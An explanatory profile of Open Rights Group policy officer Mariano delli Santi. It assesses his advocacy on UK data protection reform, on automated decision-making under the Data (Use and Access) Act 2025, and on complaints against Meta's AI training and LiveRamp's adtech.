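# Mariano delli Santi: his career and his work on UK data protection at Open Rights Group

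## Who is Mariano delli Santi, and what does he do at Open Rights Group?

Mariano delli Santi is Legal and Policy Officer at Open Rights Group (ORG), a UK non-profit that campaigns, lobbies and goes to court for privacy and free speech online. He works on data protection law, which governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal information. He briefs Parliament on changes to the law and has been involved in complaints about Meta and about online advertising. He also criticises the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which is the target of ORG's *Reset the ICO* campaign.

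Software can refuse someone a loan, reject their job application or mark their benefit claim as suspicious. The person often has no idea which facts it used, or whether those facts were right. Data protection law is one of the few tools that let them demand a copy of their data, insist on corrections and, in some cases, have a human review the decision. In 2025 Parliament changed the rules on decisions made by software, after a four-year argument in which delli Santi took part.

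### The law and the regulator

The UK's main data protection law is the UK GDPR. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in 2018, while the UK was still a member, and the UK kept it as domestic law after Brexit. The British version took effect in 2021, according to AdExchanger's *The UK’s ICO Is Helping Ad Tech Companies With Privacy Compliance*.

Under this law, an organisation needs one of a few legal grounds to use personal data, such as the person's consent or a contract with them. It has to explain what it is doing, collect no more data than it needs and keep the data secure. Until the recent reform, Article 22 also gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A decision is solely automated if a machine makes it without meaningful human involvement. The right had exceptions, such as when the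 person had explicitly consented.

The regulator is the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). It takes complaints from the public, writes guidance and investigates. Its fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of an organisation's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Conservative government set out to change data protection law almost as soon as Brexit allowed. In September 2021 it published a consultation called "Data: a new direction", which suggested removing Article 22, among many other changes. ORG wrote in its *Report and Accounts 31 October 2021* that the government wanted to "gut" the GDPR. The government introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill (DPDI Bill) in July 2022, withdrew it, and introduced a revised version in March 2023. The revised bill was still in the House of Lords when Parliament broke up for a general election in May 2024, so it did not become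 law.

Labour won the election and in October 2024 introduced its own Data (Use and Access) Bill (DUA Bill), which kept much of the Conservative text. It became the DUA Act in June 2025. The Act amends the UK GDPR, relaxes the rules on solely automated decisions, and replaces the ICO with the Information Commission.

### Training and first jobs

Delli Santi studied law at the University of Milan in Italy and then IT law at the University of Tartu in Estonia. His degrees are listed in biographies from two organisations that have hosted him as a speaker, the conference organiser GRC World Forums and the Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation. Both list a "Juris Doctor in Law" from Milan and a Master of Arts in IT Law from Tartu, without dates. "Juris Doctor" is an American title, and here it is most likely a translation of the standard Italian law degree, a five-year master's.

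Before joining ORG, he worked as legal counsel for several technology start-ups, according to GRC World Forums. The Heinrich Böll Foundation describes his work as counsel as being in data protection and "legal tech", meaning software for legal work. According to his profile on ORG's website, he was also Data Protection Officer of Volt Europa, a political party that campaigns on a common programme across European countries.

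A data protection officer is the person inside an organisation whose job is to keep it within the law on personal data. The GDPR requires one in public authorities, and in organisations whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises colleagues, checks what they do, and helps assess risky projects before they begin. Members of the public can ask the officer what data the organisation holds on them, and the regulator can also contact the officer. The organisation must not tell the officer how to do this work or dismiss them for doing it.

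Data protection is delicate work in a political party because membership records reveal people's political opinions, which the GDPR gives extra protection. Volt Europa's *Data Protection Report 2021* describes how two officers worked with the party's secretary general and technical team to handle many requests from people who wanted information about their data, or wanted it corrected or deleted. According to Volt Europa's *Data Protection Report 2022*, party colleagues asked the officers how to handle candidates' data during and after elections, and the officers joined a long discussion about what to do with the records of members who leave. The reports describe the officers' work but not who they were, so they don't show when delli Santi held the role.

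### At Open Rights Group

Open Rights Group (ORG) began in 2005 with a small group of grassroots activists. By 2021 it counted over 20,000 members and supporters. A year earlier, its *Report and Accounts 31 October 2020* gave the figure as "over 3,000 active supporters", presumably a narrower count. ORG has local groups around the country, and its work covers public education, policy research, campaigning and, where it thinks it necessary, legal action.

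The date delli Santi joined ORG is uncertain because none of his three profiles gives it. The earliest dated evidence of him there is from 10 December 2020, when campaigners in six EU countries filed complaints about real-time bidding, the split-second auctions that decide which advert appears on a web page. Reich's *New Privacy Complaints Filed In Against Invasive Online Advertising* announced the complaints for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and quoted delli Santi as ORG's legal and policy officer. The article dates the filing only as "today", but Open Rights Group's *Our fight against Adtech gets bigger* puts it on 10 December, and BusinessLIVE's *EU and Google butt heads again over online ads and privacy* (2020) reported it the same day.

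So he was in post by then, and perhaps for some time before, and he was also writing for the group. On 6 January 2021, the website TruePublica republished ORG's post about the complaints under his name, as *The Fight Against AdTech and its harmful civil liberty abuses* (Delli Santi, 2021).

His title has stayed the same. Open Rights Group says he supports its "strategic litigation and political advocacy efforts", with a focus on data protection, artificial intelligence (AI) and the growing gap between EU and UK rules.

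Strategic litigation means choosing a case for the rule it might change as well as for what the claimant could win. One example is ORG's challenge to the "immigration exemption" in the Data Protection Act 2018, which let the Home Office refuse people access to their own data in immigration matters. Without that data, it is much harder to get an official's mistake overturned. ORG sued together with the3million, a group for EU citizens in the UK. They lost in the High Court in October 2019, but the case led the Home Office to reveal that it used the exemption in 60% of immigration-related requests for data. On 26 May 2021 the Court of Appeal unanimously found the exemption incompatible with the GDPR. The case should not be credited to delli Santi, because it started before his first known appearance at ORG and a colleague, the policy manager Sahdya Darr, spoke for the group when it ended.

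Political advocacy covers the briefings, written evidence and meetings ORG uses to try to persuade MPs, peers and officials. The gap between EU and UK law matters a great deal in this work because it affects business. Personal data flows freely from the EU to the UK only because the EU has made an adequacy decision, a finding that the UK protects the data well enough. If the UK loosens its law too far, the EU can withdraw the finding, and companies would then need separate legal safeguards for their transfers. Privacy campaigners can therefore make a commercial argument to ministers who are not persuaded by one about rights. GRC World Forums also billed Delli Santi for a session on international data transfers at PrivSec London, a conference for privacy and security professionals.

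### Covid-19

His early work at ORG also covered the pandemic. ORG credits him with assessing what public health programmes meant for the privacy and data protection of UK residents. It issued most of this work in its own name, so it is unclear which papers he wrote.

The best-known episode concerned Test and Trace, the programme in England that tracked down people who had been near someone infected, which started on 28 May 2020. Data protection law requires an organisation to analyse the dangers in writing, in a data protection impact assessment, before it begins a high-risk use of personal data. A national database of infections and contacts plainly qualifies, but the government had not done an assessment. It admitted this after Open Rights Group threatened to sue, and the group's *Demand privacy protections for Test & Trace* concluded that the whole programme had operated unlawfully from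 its first day.

The health department replied that it had no evidence that anyone had used the data unlawfully. ORG disputed this in a submission to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Test and Trace briefing for JCHR*, citing press reports that contact-tracing data had appeared in Facebook groups and that men had used such data to harass women. The two sides were partly addressing different issues, because a missing assessment is a breach whether or not anyone is harmed. The press reports, if accurate, concerned the kind of harm that an assessment is meant to prevent.

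By the end of October 2020, Open Rights Group (ORG) had published many articles on Covid, including 19 that it lists by title, on subjects from the contact-tracing app to the customer details that pubs had to collect. Delli Santi may have worked on some of them, but all predate the first firm evidence of him at the organisation. He is more likely to have been involved in ORG's Covid work in 2021, when he was certainly on the staff. That year ORG responded to a government review of "COVID-status certification" (vaccine passports), and in early September it met the Scottish Government's certification team to suggest safeguards and means of redress. ORG names no individual in its account of either, and admits that its advice could not have changed the outcome of the vote on the Scottish scheme.

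### Advisory roles

Delli Santi has also sat on several outside bodies. The best documented is the One Login Inclusion and Privacy Advisory Group. GOV.UK One Login is a single account for signing in to government services and proving one's identity. The group advised on the risks that a badly designed system could shut out people without a passport or a smartphone, or let officials link records that citizens expected to stay separate. According to Government Digital Service's *One Login Inclusion and Privacy Advisory Group*, the group was formed in November 2023 by merging two older panels and was independent of government, with members free to express their views. Its 20 members included delli Santi for ORG and people from Citizens Advice, Privacy International, Big Brother Watch and the ICO.

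The group did not last long. It reviewed the government's principles for identity services and concluded that they still held, and officials then published an account of how One Login followed them. Biometric Update's *UK shuts down privacy and inclusion advisory group for One Login* reported one meeting in November 2023 and three more between February and May 2024, after which the group seems to have gone dormant. News of its closure came in February 2025. Delli Santi missed at least one of the meetings, as the minutes for 27 March 2024 in Government Digital Service's *One Login Inclusion and Privacy Advisory Group (OLIPAG)* (2024) list him among the apologies. His membership is good evidence that officials wanted ORG involved, but weak evidence of influence, because the programme only had to consider the group's advice.

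The evidence for two other public roles comes from Open Rights Group's own profile of delli Santi, which gives no dates or details of what he contributed. He was on a pilot public engagement panel of the Scottish Data and Intelligence Network, through which public bodies in Scotland shared data during the pandemic. He was also in a working group on the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a set of non-binding principles that UNESCO's member states adopted in November 2021. The group was part of PATH-AI, a project of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, with partners in Edinburgh and Japan. The project studied how ideas of privacy, agency and trust in AI vary between cultures. Delli Santi has also advised Creating Future Us, a not-for-profit that promotes ethical investment in technology.

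His most surprising affiliation is with the Coalition for Privacy Compliance in Advertising, where he sits on the Board of Experts. The coalition is largely an industry project. Its founder, Mattia Fosci, runs an advertising data company called Anonymised, and its partners include trade bodies for online publishers and for advertisers. In October 2024 the coalition announced that it was working with the ICO on a certificate for advertising technology (AOP, *CPCA and ICO begin development of world’s first regulator-approved privacy certification*, 2024). The coalition drafts the criteria and a method of auditing companies against them, and the ICO decides whether the criteria are good enough. A company that passes the audit can show customers that it complies with the UK GDPR.

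Fosci told AdExchanger that ICO officials objected to a draft press release about "gray areas" in the law. They thought two ICO reports, from 2019 and 2021, had already explained what companies must do, and that the problem was an unwillingness to understand them.

ORG, one of the more litigious campaign groups, had taken the ICO to a tribunal for closing a complaint about the same industry without acting on it. Fosci also told AdExchanger that campaign groups sometimes hold "hardcore uncompromising positions" and cannot take part in the conversations the coalition wants, though "reasonable" ones were welcome to join. Delli Santi apparently did not join.

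## What has he told Parliament about automated decisions and data protection reform?

Delli Santi asked Parliament to keep Article 22 and extend it to more decisions, but Parliament replaced it. He made his case in two briefings for the DUA Bill's second readings, the debates in which each House considers a bill's general principles. His *Data Use and Access Bill* was for the Lords in November 2024, and his *Briefing* (2025) was for the Commons the following February. Their pages on automated decisions are almost identical. His written evidence for the Commons committee stage, *DUA Bill* (2025), covers ministers' powers, the EU, AI training and the regulator, but has no section on automated decisions.

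His public criticism began on the day the government published the bill. Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public* quoted his warning that in policing, welfare and immigration "life-changing decisions could be made without human review".

### Article 22 and its replacement

Article 22 had three exceptions. An organisation could fully automate a significant decision if the person explicitly consented, if the decision was necessary for a contract with them, or if a law authorised it and contained suitable safeguards. Under the consent and contract exceptions, people could still give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

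Clause 80 of the bill replaced Article 22 with four new articles. Article 22A contains the definitions, including the test of "meaningful human involvement". Article 22B still restricts decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records or political opinions. These need either the person's explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that requires the decision. Most other automated decisions are no longer prohibited, but under Article 22C the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets ministers adjust the scheme.

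Delli Santi told both Houses that people would lose the right "in most circumstances". There is disagreement about whether this leaves people worse off, but nobody seriously disputes his description. Wiggin's *Automated Decision-Making* quotes the government calling the result a "more permissive framework". Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports that the ICO has described the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

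According to delli Santi, the government argued that Clause 80 would clarify when the safeguards apply. He replied that the new articles add neither clarity nor any new safeguard. That claim is too strong, because Article 22 never defined meaningful human involvement and organisations had to rely on guidance, whereas Article 22A at least puts the test into law. Article 22C also lists a duty to inform people alongside the three older safeguards, although other parts of the UK GDPR already required some of that information.

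### A refused loan

Suppose Maya applies online for a £5,000 loan. Software looks at her income and payment history and refuses her within seconds. No employee sees the application, and the lender uses no sensitive data.

For loans, the old Article 22 right was often weaker than its wording suggests. The lender needed one of the exceptions to automate the decision. If it asked for Maya's explicit consent and she said no, an employee would have had to decide. But the lender could also have argued that automation was necessary for the contract, perhaps because it handled thousands of applications a day. If that argument held, Maya could only have asked for a person to review the loan refusal afterwards.

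Under the new rules, the lender needs no exception. It can rely on its legitimate interests, according to JMW's *Automated Decision Making and Data Protection*, so it doesn't need Maya's consent. After the refusal, she can demand an explanation and a human review. The explanation might improve, because Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says the ICO's draft guidance calls for "decision-specific information about the actual outcome", and that a general privacy notice would not be enough. But Maya can no longer insist on human involvement before the refusal, which matters because plenty of people never appeal.

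According to delli Santi, the government responded at a ministerial roundtable attended by ORG that people could still opt out through Article 21, the right to object. He called this incorrect. He wrote that the right to object has conditions and that an organisation can override it in its own interests, so the burden moves to the individual.

Article 21, in the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*, supports only part of this. Maya would have to give grounds "relating to his or her particular situation", and a general dislike of computers making decisions might not be enough. But once she gives her grounds, the lender must stop using her data unless it "demonstrates compelling legitimate grounds" that override her interests. Delli Santi reversed this burden of proof when he wrote that the individual has to prove that their objection prevails. He also called the Article 22 right "unconditional",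 although the same section lists its exceptions.

His conclusion is still right, but there are better reasons for it. Article 21 applies only when an organisation relies on legitimate interests or a public task, so if Maya's lender relies on the contract, she has no right to object. Even if she could object and succeeded, the lender would have to stop using her data, but Article 21 wouldn't require it to have an employee consider her application. She could be left with neither a loan nor a decision. The human review in Article 22C would help her far more than the right to object, so the government chose a poor argument for its bill.

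### AI adoption and public trust

The government's main reason for Clause 80 was to help AI spread through the economy. Delli Santi thinks the clause will do the opposite in the long run. In his view, weaker rules reduce the incentive to build safe systems, leave the public to bear the consequences of bad decisions, and eventually turn people against the technology.

TechUK, a trade association for technology companies, gives the industry's side in its *Briefing on Automated Decision Making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill*. It says most automated decisions are low-risk and that the bill would let organisations use them more widely, while people could still challenge the high-risk ones. It cites the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which cut its processing time for paper letters by 90%. Other examples include faster logins and software that matches customers with a suitable tax specialist.

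These systems are useful, but it is hard to see how Article 22 hindered them, since it covered only decisions with significant effects, which sorting letters doesn't normally have. TechUK also counts "initial credit eligibility checks" as low-risk, but Maya might disagree if the check ended her application. Its stronger example is benefit fraud, for which it cites a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimate that algorithms could save about £1.6 billion by 2030–31.

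The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, provides some evidence for delli Santi's view on trust in its *Policy briefing* (2025). In its survey of the British public, 50% wanted clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision. The briefing also cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which participants were 7% more likely to support automated decisions when a human was involved. But in the same experiment, human involvement generally made the decisions less accurate. Delli Santi's briefings do not address this trade-off, which complicates the case for more human review.

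### Court cases and partly automated decisions

Delli Santi calls Article 22 "highly effective". He says it protected workers from unfair wage deductions and dismissals, citing an Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruling against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and protected people from unfair credit scoring, citing a case at the EU's Court of Justice about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Both courts were applying the EU's version of the law, and UK courts no longer have to follow new EU rulings. The cases are good evidence of what the wording can achieve but weaker evidence that it was protecting people in Britain, and he cites no British judgment.

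His British example is the DWP, whose algorithms, he writes, "falsely flagged" 200,000 people for fraudulent activity. The Guardian headline in his footnote is a little milder, referring to "possible fraud and error". Article 22 might not have helped these people. If an official properly examined each case before deciding whether to stop a payment, the decision was not solely automated, and the article did not apply.

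That gap is the best reason for his most ambitious proposal, to extend Article 22 to partly automated decisions. Delli Santi noted that the ICO had recommended this in its 2021 response to the government's consultation. The ICO had apparently changed its mind by the time of the DUA Bill, when techUK quoted it as saying that the new approach "strikes a good balance".

Later findings on recruitment support his concern. According to Arnold & Porter's *UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the ICO found that many employers using automated hiring tools were probably making solely automated decisions, and that several did not know or admit it. Many organisations said a human reviewed the results, but Reed Smith's *ICO’s AI code of practice on the horizon* describes these reviews as often "inconsistent, superficial or unevenly applied".

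The law already covers employers who give applications only a token review, because such a review does not count as meaningful involvement, so a defender of Clause 80 could argue that the remedy is enforcement. But a rejected applicant cannot see whether a recruiter spent ten minutes or two seconds on an application. If the law also covered partly automated decisions, the applicant would not have to prove that the review was a token one.

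The difficulty is that the law would then cover much else. A bank manager who glances at a credit score is, in some sense, making a partly automated decision. Delli Santi did not define the term or suggest wording for an amendment. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed a narrower, more fully drafted amendment, under which human involvement would count only if the person had the "competence and authority to understand and alter the decision". The final Act contains neither change.

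### The Act and the guidance

Clause 80 became section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, and it still replaces Article 22 with a right of challenge. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* brought it into force on 5 February 2026. The old safeguards continue to apply to decisions organisations took before that date.

Delli Santi warned that life-changing decisions could go ahead without human review. Under the final text, this can happen in welfare and immigration when people do not ask for a review, which Article 22C lets them obtain. Police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as preventing crime, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

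He also said that Article 22D would let ministers exempt chosen systems from the safeguards. The Act does not allow this directly, because ministers may not use their regulations on safeguards to amend Article 22C. But they can achieve much the same result by making regulations under which a particular kind of decision counts as having meaningful human involvement, or as not having a significant effect. Article 22C would then no longer apply to it. The Ada Lovelace Institute saw the same danger, and warned that a government could waive the restrictions where it is impractical for a human to influence the technology. The government justified these powers by saying that technology and public expectations keep changing.

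Much now depends on how the ICO interprets the law. It published its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. Since 12 May it has also had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account. Arnold & Porter expected the final guidance in the summer of 2026 and the code in 2027. However, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. Organisations have apparently been under the new rules for most of a year with only draft guidance to explain them.

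### Access to data and police records

Delli Santi also objected to a change in people's right to obtain a copy of their data. The bill required an organisation to provide only what it could find in a "reasonable and proportionate search". He argued that this rewards bad record-keeping, because a company that builds an AI system in which data is hard to find will have less to hand over. His concern is reasonable, though a court might well decide that a company cannot use its own poor record-keeping as an excuse.

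Another clause removed the requirement for police to record why they looked at someone's file. In his evidence to the Commons committee, delli Santi pointed out that the Metropolitan Police had investigated more than 100 staff over inappropriate access to information about Sarah Everard, who was murdered by a serving officer in 2021. He asked MPs to delete the clause.

### Henry VIII powers

A Henry VIII power lets ministers change an Act of Parliament through regulations, which MPs can approve or reject but normally cannot amend. Delli Santi identified several in the bill. Ministers could add to a list of "recognised legitimate interests", purposes for which an organisation may use personal data without weighing the effect on the people concerned. They could also change which kinds of data count as sensitive and approve data transfers to other countries.

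He mainly objects that Parliament has little real control over such regulations. He cites a Hansard Society finding that the Commons had not rejected any since 1979, which weakens the defence that both Houses must approve regulations under Article 22D. He also quotes a Lords committee that called Henry VIII powers "constitutionally anomalous", although the committee was writing about such powers in general, before this bill existed.

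In his evidence to the Commons committee, he goes further and warns that a "rogue" government could use the powers to legalise a mass seizure of public data, as he says DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, attempted in the United States. He even mentions a coup. MPs who trust the current ministers with the powers are also giving them to future ministers, though a government prepared to go to such extremes might not be deterred by the lack of a regulation.

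He argued less convincingly that ministers either would never use the powers, and so did not need them, or could use them in ways that endangered the EU adequacy decision. Ministers could also use them harmlessly, or to add safeguards, which Article 22D expressly allows. More practically, he proposed that if Parliament insisted on granting the powers, it should let courts strike down any exemption that was not limited, proportionate and properly safeguarded.

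### The EU adequacy decision

Delli Santi told MPs that the bill could lead the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the UK's adequacy decision, at a cost of £1 billion to £1.6 billion. The figure comes from *The cost of data inadequacy*, a 2020 report by the New Economics Foundation, a think tank. He used it more than four years later without updating it. He describes it as covering only legal and compliance costs, so lost trade would add to it. His Commons briefing is also inconsistent about the cost to each small business, which is "at least" £10,000 in the summary but an average of £10,000 in the appendix. The total is best read as a rough estimate.

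He was right about what worried the EU. He listed complaints from members of the European Parliament about automated decisions, ministers' powers and the regulator's independence. Mondaq's *UK data protection and privacy reform goes live* confirms that the European Commission scrutinised the changes to automated decisions and international transfers when it reviewed the UK's adequacy status. It adds that fear of losing adequacy had stopped the government from attempting more sweeping reform. This suggests the commercial argument influenced the government, though not necessarily because he made it.

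The European Commission nevertheless renewed the UK's adequacy status in December 2025, after the DUA Act had become law. The renewal lasts until December 2031, so the costs he warned of have not occurred. However, he was mainly warning about the EU's Court of Justice, which is not bound by the Commission's approval. The court struck down two Commission decisions on data transfers to the United States, in 2015 and 2020. A challenge to the UK decision remains possible, but it looks less likely to succeed than his briefing implied, unless ministers use their new powers in a way that alarms the EU.

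### Elections, AI models and US transfers

Delli Santi has made related arguments on Open Rights Group's blog. On 22 April 2024 he introduced a briefing which warned that the DPDI Bill could enable electoral manipulation through data analytics. He later welcomed Labour's decision to leave that bill's wider rules on "democratic engagement" out of the DUA Bill. On 26 July 2024 he discussed Labour's promise of binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models, and asked whether the party would protect rights as well as promote growth. His post of 2 July 2026, "The end is nigh for US data transfers", starts from a US Supreme Court ruling that the president can remove members of public offices at will. The ruling presumably matters because the EU's agreement on data transfers to the United States relies on independent American oversight bodies. The UK's arrangement extends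 that agreement, so it would also be at risk if the EU's court struck the agreement down.

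## How has he challenged the use of personal data for AI training and advertising?

Delli Santi's most direct challenge to an AI company concerns his own data. On 16 July 2024, he and four ORG colleagues complained to the ICO about Meta's plan to train AI on Facebook and Instagram posts. ORG represented all five under a UK GDPR provision that lets non-profits complain on people's behalf. The 42-page complaint, published by Open Rights Group (2024), lists him as a complainant but doesn't identify who wrote it.

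Meta announced in May that it would change its privacy policy on 26 June. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained in 11 EU countries, and on 14 June Meta paused the plan in the EU and the UK. ORG complained anyway, because nothing legally prevented Meta from starting again. ORG's complaint seems to borrow from noyb's text, since one of its illustrations is a Meta email in German.

### The legitimate interests test

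Meta relied on legitimate interests as its legal ground instead of asking for consent. To use this ground, a company must have a legitimate interest, it must need the data to pursue that interest, and people's rights must not outweigh it. The complainants argue that Meta fails all three steps of this test.

Meta described its interest as developing and improving "artificial intelligence technology". The complainants reply that the technology is a means, not an aim, just as an aeroplane is a means of getting to Paris. Meta's wording could cover a photo filter, a credit score or a military drone, so users don't know the purpose and cannot judge it.

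They also argue that making money is not a legitimate interest, and cite a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice against Meta's personalised advertising. But Open Rights Group's *Response to the ICO "Consent or Pay" Consultation* (2024), written three months earlier, describes the same ruling as finding that Meta failed the balancing test, which is narrower than finding that it had no legitimate interest at all.

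On necessity, they point out that other developers have built AI with far less data, and that Meta offered no age limit on posts and no anonymisation. They also mention AI systems that do not learn from past data, but these are irrelevant to a chatbot, which has to learn from a lot of text.

Their case is strongest on the balancing step. Someone who joined Facebook in 2007 could hardly have expected their data to train an AI model in 2024. The data also includes political opinions, health problems and other sensitive information, for which legitimate interests is not a sufficient ground. Meta had told the EU's Court of Justice that it does not separate such data from the rest.

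The complainants may have overstated the range of data Meta would use, though. They took the privacy policy to allow training on private posts, because Meta expressly excluded only messages between friends and family. In *AI hot mess*, the legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch notes that Meta had said in June 2024 that it would use only public content. The complainants could answer that the policy itself contained no such limit.

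### Opting out

The complainants counted 11 steps between Meta's email and a confirmed opt-out. The subject line mentioned a privacy policy update but not the right to object. Users who clicked the link had to log in and then landed on their newsfeed, so they had to go back to the email and click again. On the form, they had to give their country and email address, which Meta already had, and their reasons for objecting.

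When one complainant, Aislinn Lambert, gave a generic reason, Meta approved her objection within 50 seconds. ORG concluded that the review was fake and that the questions were meant to discourage people. That is plausible, but the fast approval also suggests that Meta was granting objections more freely than the law required, since Article 21 lets a company require grounds specific to the person.

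Even after an objection, Meta could still use a photo of Lambert that a friend had posted, and it said objections would apply only "going forward". The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner (2025) later confirmed to users that the influence of training data "cannot be removed from the model" with current technology.

This is why the complainants wanted the ICO to act before training began. They asked for a binding order to stop Meta using UK users' data without consent, a full investigation, a fine, and a ban on using personal data for undefined AI without an opt-in.

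### The ICO's reply

On 13 September 2024, Meta announced that it would resume using UK users' personal data to train AI. The same day, the ICO (2024) said that Meta had made it simpler to object and given people longer to do so, but that the regulator had "not provided regulatory approval". Delli Santi, speaking as a complainant, called the simpler opt-out "an inadequate response" in Open Rights Group's *ICO fails UK Meta users and allows social media giant to resume*.

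The ICO's head of public affairs, Oliver O'Callaghan (2024), answered the complaint on 25 September in a letter, *ICO response to ORG complaint against Meta and AI*. He wrote that the ICO had "taken note" of the complaint and was confident in its approach, and he offered a meeting. He did not say whether Meta passed the three-step test.

The ICO then closed the complaint. According to Open Rights Group's *ICO’s failure to enforce is putting the public at risk*, the regulator refused to give details of its discussions with Meta, citing a confidentiality rule in the Data Protection Act. On 14 November 2024, MLex's *UK data regulator is 'overly cautious' in enforcement, campaigners allege* reported ORG's protest. The complainants did not get the order they wanted or a reasoned decision on whether the training was lawful.

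### Were UK users less protected than EU users?

In a post of 8 October 2024, *The ICO is leaving an AI enforcement gap in the UK*, delli Santi compared how companies were using UK and EU data to train AI. Meta had resumed its plan in the UK while its EU plan was still on hold. X had promised to suspend training on EU data after the Irish regulator took it to court, but he found no similar action from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). LinkedIn had started using UK data without trying to do the same in the EU, though it had since paused.

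He was right at the time, but the gap soon narrowed. Meta began training on EU users' data on 27 May 2025, also without consent, about eight months after it resumed in the UK. By September, Bloomberg Law's *Meta, LinkedIn Capitalize on Legal Window to Mine EU User Data* (2025) reported that Meta and LinkedIn were both relying on legitimate interests and an opt-out in the EU. EU users had gained a delay and closer supervision, but still had no right to be asked for consent first.

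The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), which supervises Meta in the EU, had raised concerns about the original plan before the pause, but eventually let a revised version proceed. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta to report to DPC on AI-model training* (2025) reported that Meta would have to assess its own safeguards by October 2025. The ICO had promised only to monitor the situation.

On 23 May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne in Germany also rejected arguments much like those of the ORG complainants, refusing a consumer group's request to stop the training. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the court accepted Meta's stated economic interest in developing and marketing a new AI product. On necessity, Digital Watch's *German court allows Meta to use Facebook and Instagram data* reported that the judges saw no equally effective and less intrusive method. They also noted that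 Meta planned to use only public data and had informed its users.

The law firm Freshfields (2025) found the ruling convincing and in line with a December 2024 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators. Pesch disagrees, objecting that the court relied on informal statements from a Meta manager and on a one-page press release that the Irish regulator issued the night before the hearing. The court also ruled in urgent proceedings, in which judges review a case only briefly.

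In August 2025 another German court dismissed a Dutch foundation's application because the matter was not urgent enough, so it did not settle whether the training was lawful. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, dropped his own plan for emergency action but told Computer Weekly he was "quite sure" that the EU's Court of Justice would eventually decide the question. That court could still accept delli Santi's reading of the law. So far, though, events in the EU count against his suggestion that a firmer regulator would have made Meta ask for consent.

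### Does training without consent favour large platforms?

In the same post, delli Santi argued that training without consent also harms competition. AI developers are running short of new data, so it is becoming more valuable. If Meta, X and Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn) can take their users' posts without consent, newcomers and companies that ask permission fall behind.

This is plausible, but a consent rule could favour the same companies. Meta can ask every user for consent the next time they open the app, while a small developer that collects text from the web usually has no way to contact the people who wrote it.

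He also wrote that people are usually keen to consent to products that serve their needs, so avoiding consent is the "strongest evidence" that companies doubt the value of their own AI. That doesn't follow, because a user gets the same chatbot whether or not her posts helped to train it, so she could like the product and still refuse consent.

### His proposal to Parliament

In his February 2025 evidence to the Commons, delli Santi proposed an amendment to Article 6 of the UK GDPR. It would stop developers from relying on legitimate interests to build an AI model unless they let anyone use, study, modify and share all its components free of charge, including the code, parameters and training data. Other developers would, in practice, usually need consent.

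He compared the issue to copyright, saying that using work without permission moves wealth from artists to large technology companies. He said taking personal data would likewise enrich those companies "without putting a single pound in our pockets". He wanted to leave room for open-source and non-commercial research, which would still have to pass the ordinary balancing test.

The strongest objection is that the amendment would also restrict useful systems unrelated to chatbots. Suppose a bank trains a model on its customers' payments to detect fraud. The UK GDPR gives fraud prevention as an example of a legitimate interest, as the Meta complainants acknowledged. Under the amendment, the bank could rely on that interest only if it published the model and the payment records, and if it asked for consent instead, fraudsters could refuse.

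The open-release condition is also odd in a privacy law, because the developer would have to publish the very data that the law is meant to protect. He said he wanted to restrict commercial models, but his wording would ban a charity's private model and exempt a company's fully open one. He also didn't define "Artificial Intelligence models", although he and his fellow complainants had criticised Meta for using a similar term without defining it.

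A narrower amendment, covering only social media companies that reuse their users' posts for general-purpose AI, would have answered most of these objections. Parliament did not adopt his version in the DUA Act.

### Online advertising and LiveRamp

ORG's dispute with the advertising industry is older, and delli Santi joined it late. In 2018 Jim Killock, ORG's executive director, and Michael Veale of University College London complained to the ICO about real-time bidding. Digital Freedom Fund's *The adtech industry's unlawful data flows* describes the complaint as part of a joint action with Johnny Ryan of the browser company Brave against Google and the trade body IAB.

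The ICO largely agreed with them in a 2019 report, then closed the complaint in August 2020. ORG lost its appeal the following year. Delli Santi's first recorded contribution to the campaign was his comment on the follow-up complaints of December 2020.

On 28 February 2024 ORG filed new complaints, this time about LiveRamp, a data broker. One went to the ICO on behalf of Killock and the other to the French regulator, CNIL, on behalf of the French activists Noémie Levain and Benoît Piédallu. Neither the UK complaint nor *ORG submits complaints about intrusive LiveRamp adtech system*, the group's announcement of both complaints, names delli Santi.

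The evidence came from *Pervasive identity surveillance for marketing purposes* (Christl and Toner, 2024), a 61-page study that ORG commissioned from Cracked Labs, an Austrian research institute. The study found that LiveRamp held identity records on about 700 million people, including 45 million in the UK. The records link names and home addresses to email addresses, phones and browsers.

A shop, for example, can send a customer's email address to LiveRamp, which finds the matching record and returns a code called a RampID. The shop can use the code to recognise the customer elsewhere online or to combine its data with another company's. LiveRamp does not normally reveal the person's name, but Christl and Toner argue that the code can link databases more effectively than a name would. The system also works without third-party cookies, the files that advertisers have traditionally used to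 follow people between websites.

Their study is based mainly on LiveRamp's own software documents and marketing material. It shows what the system can do, but the researchers admit that how clients use it remains largely unclear.

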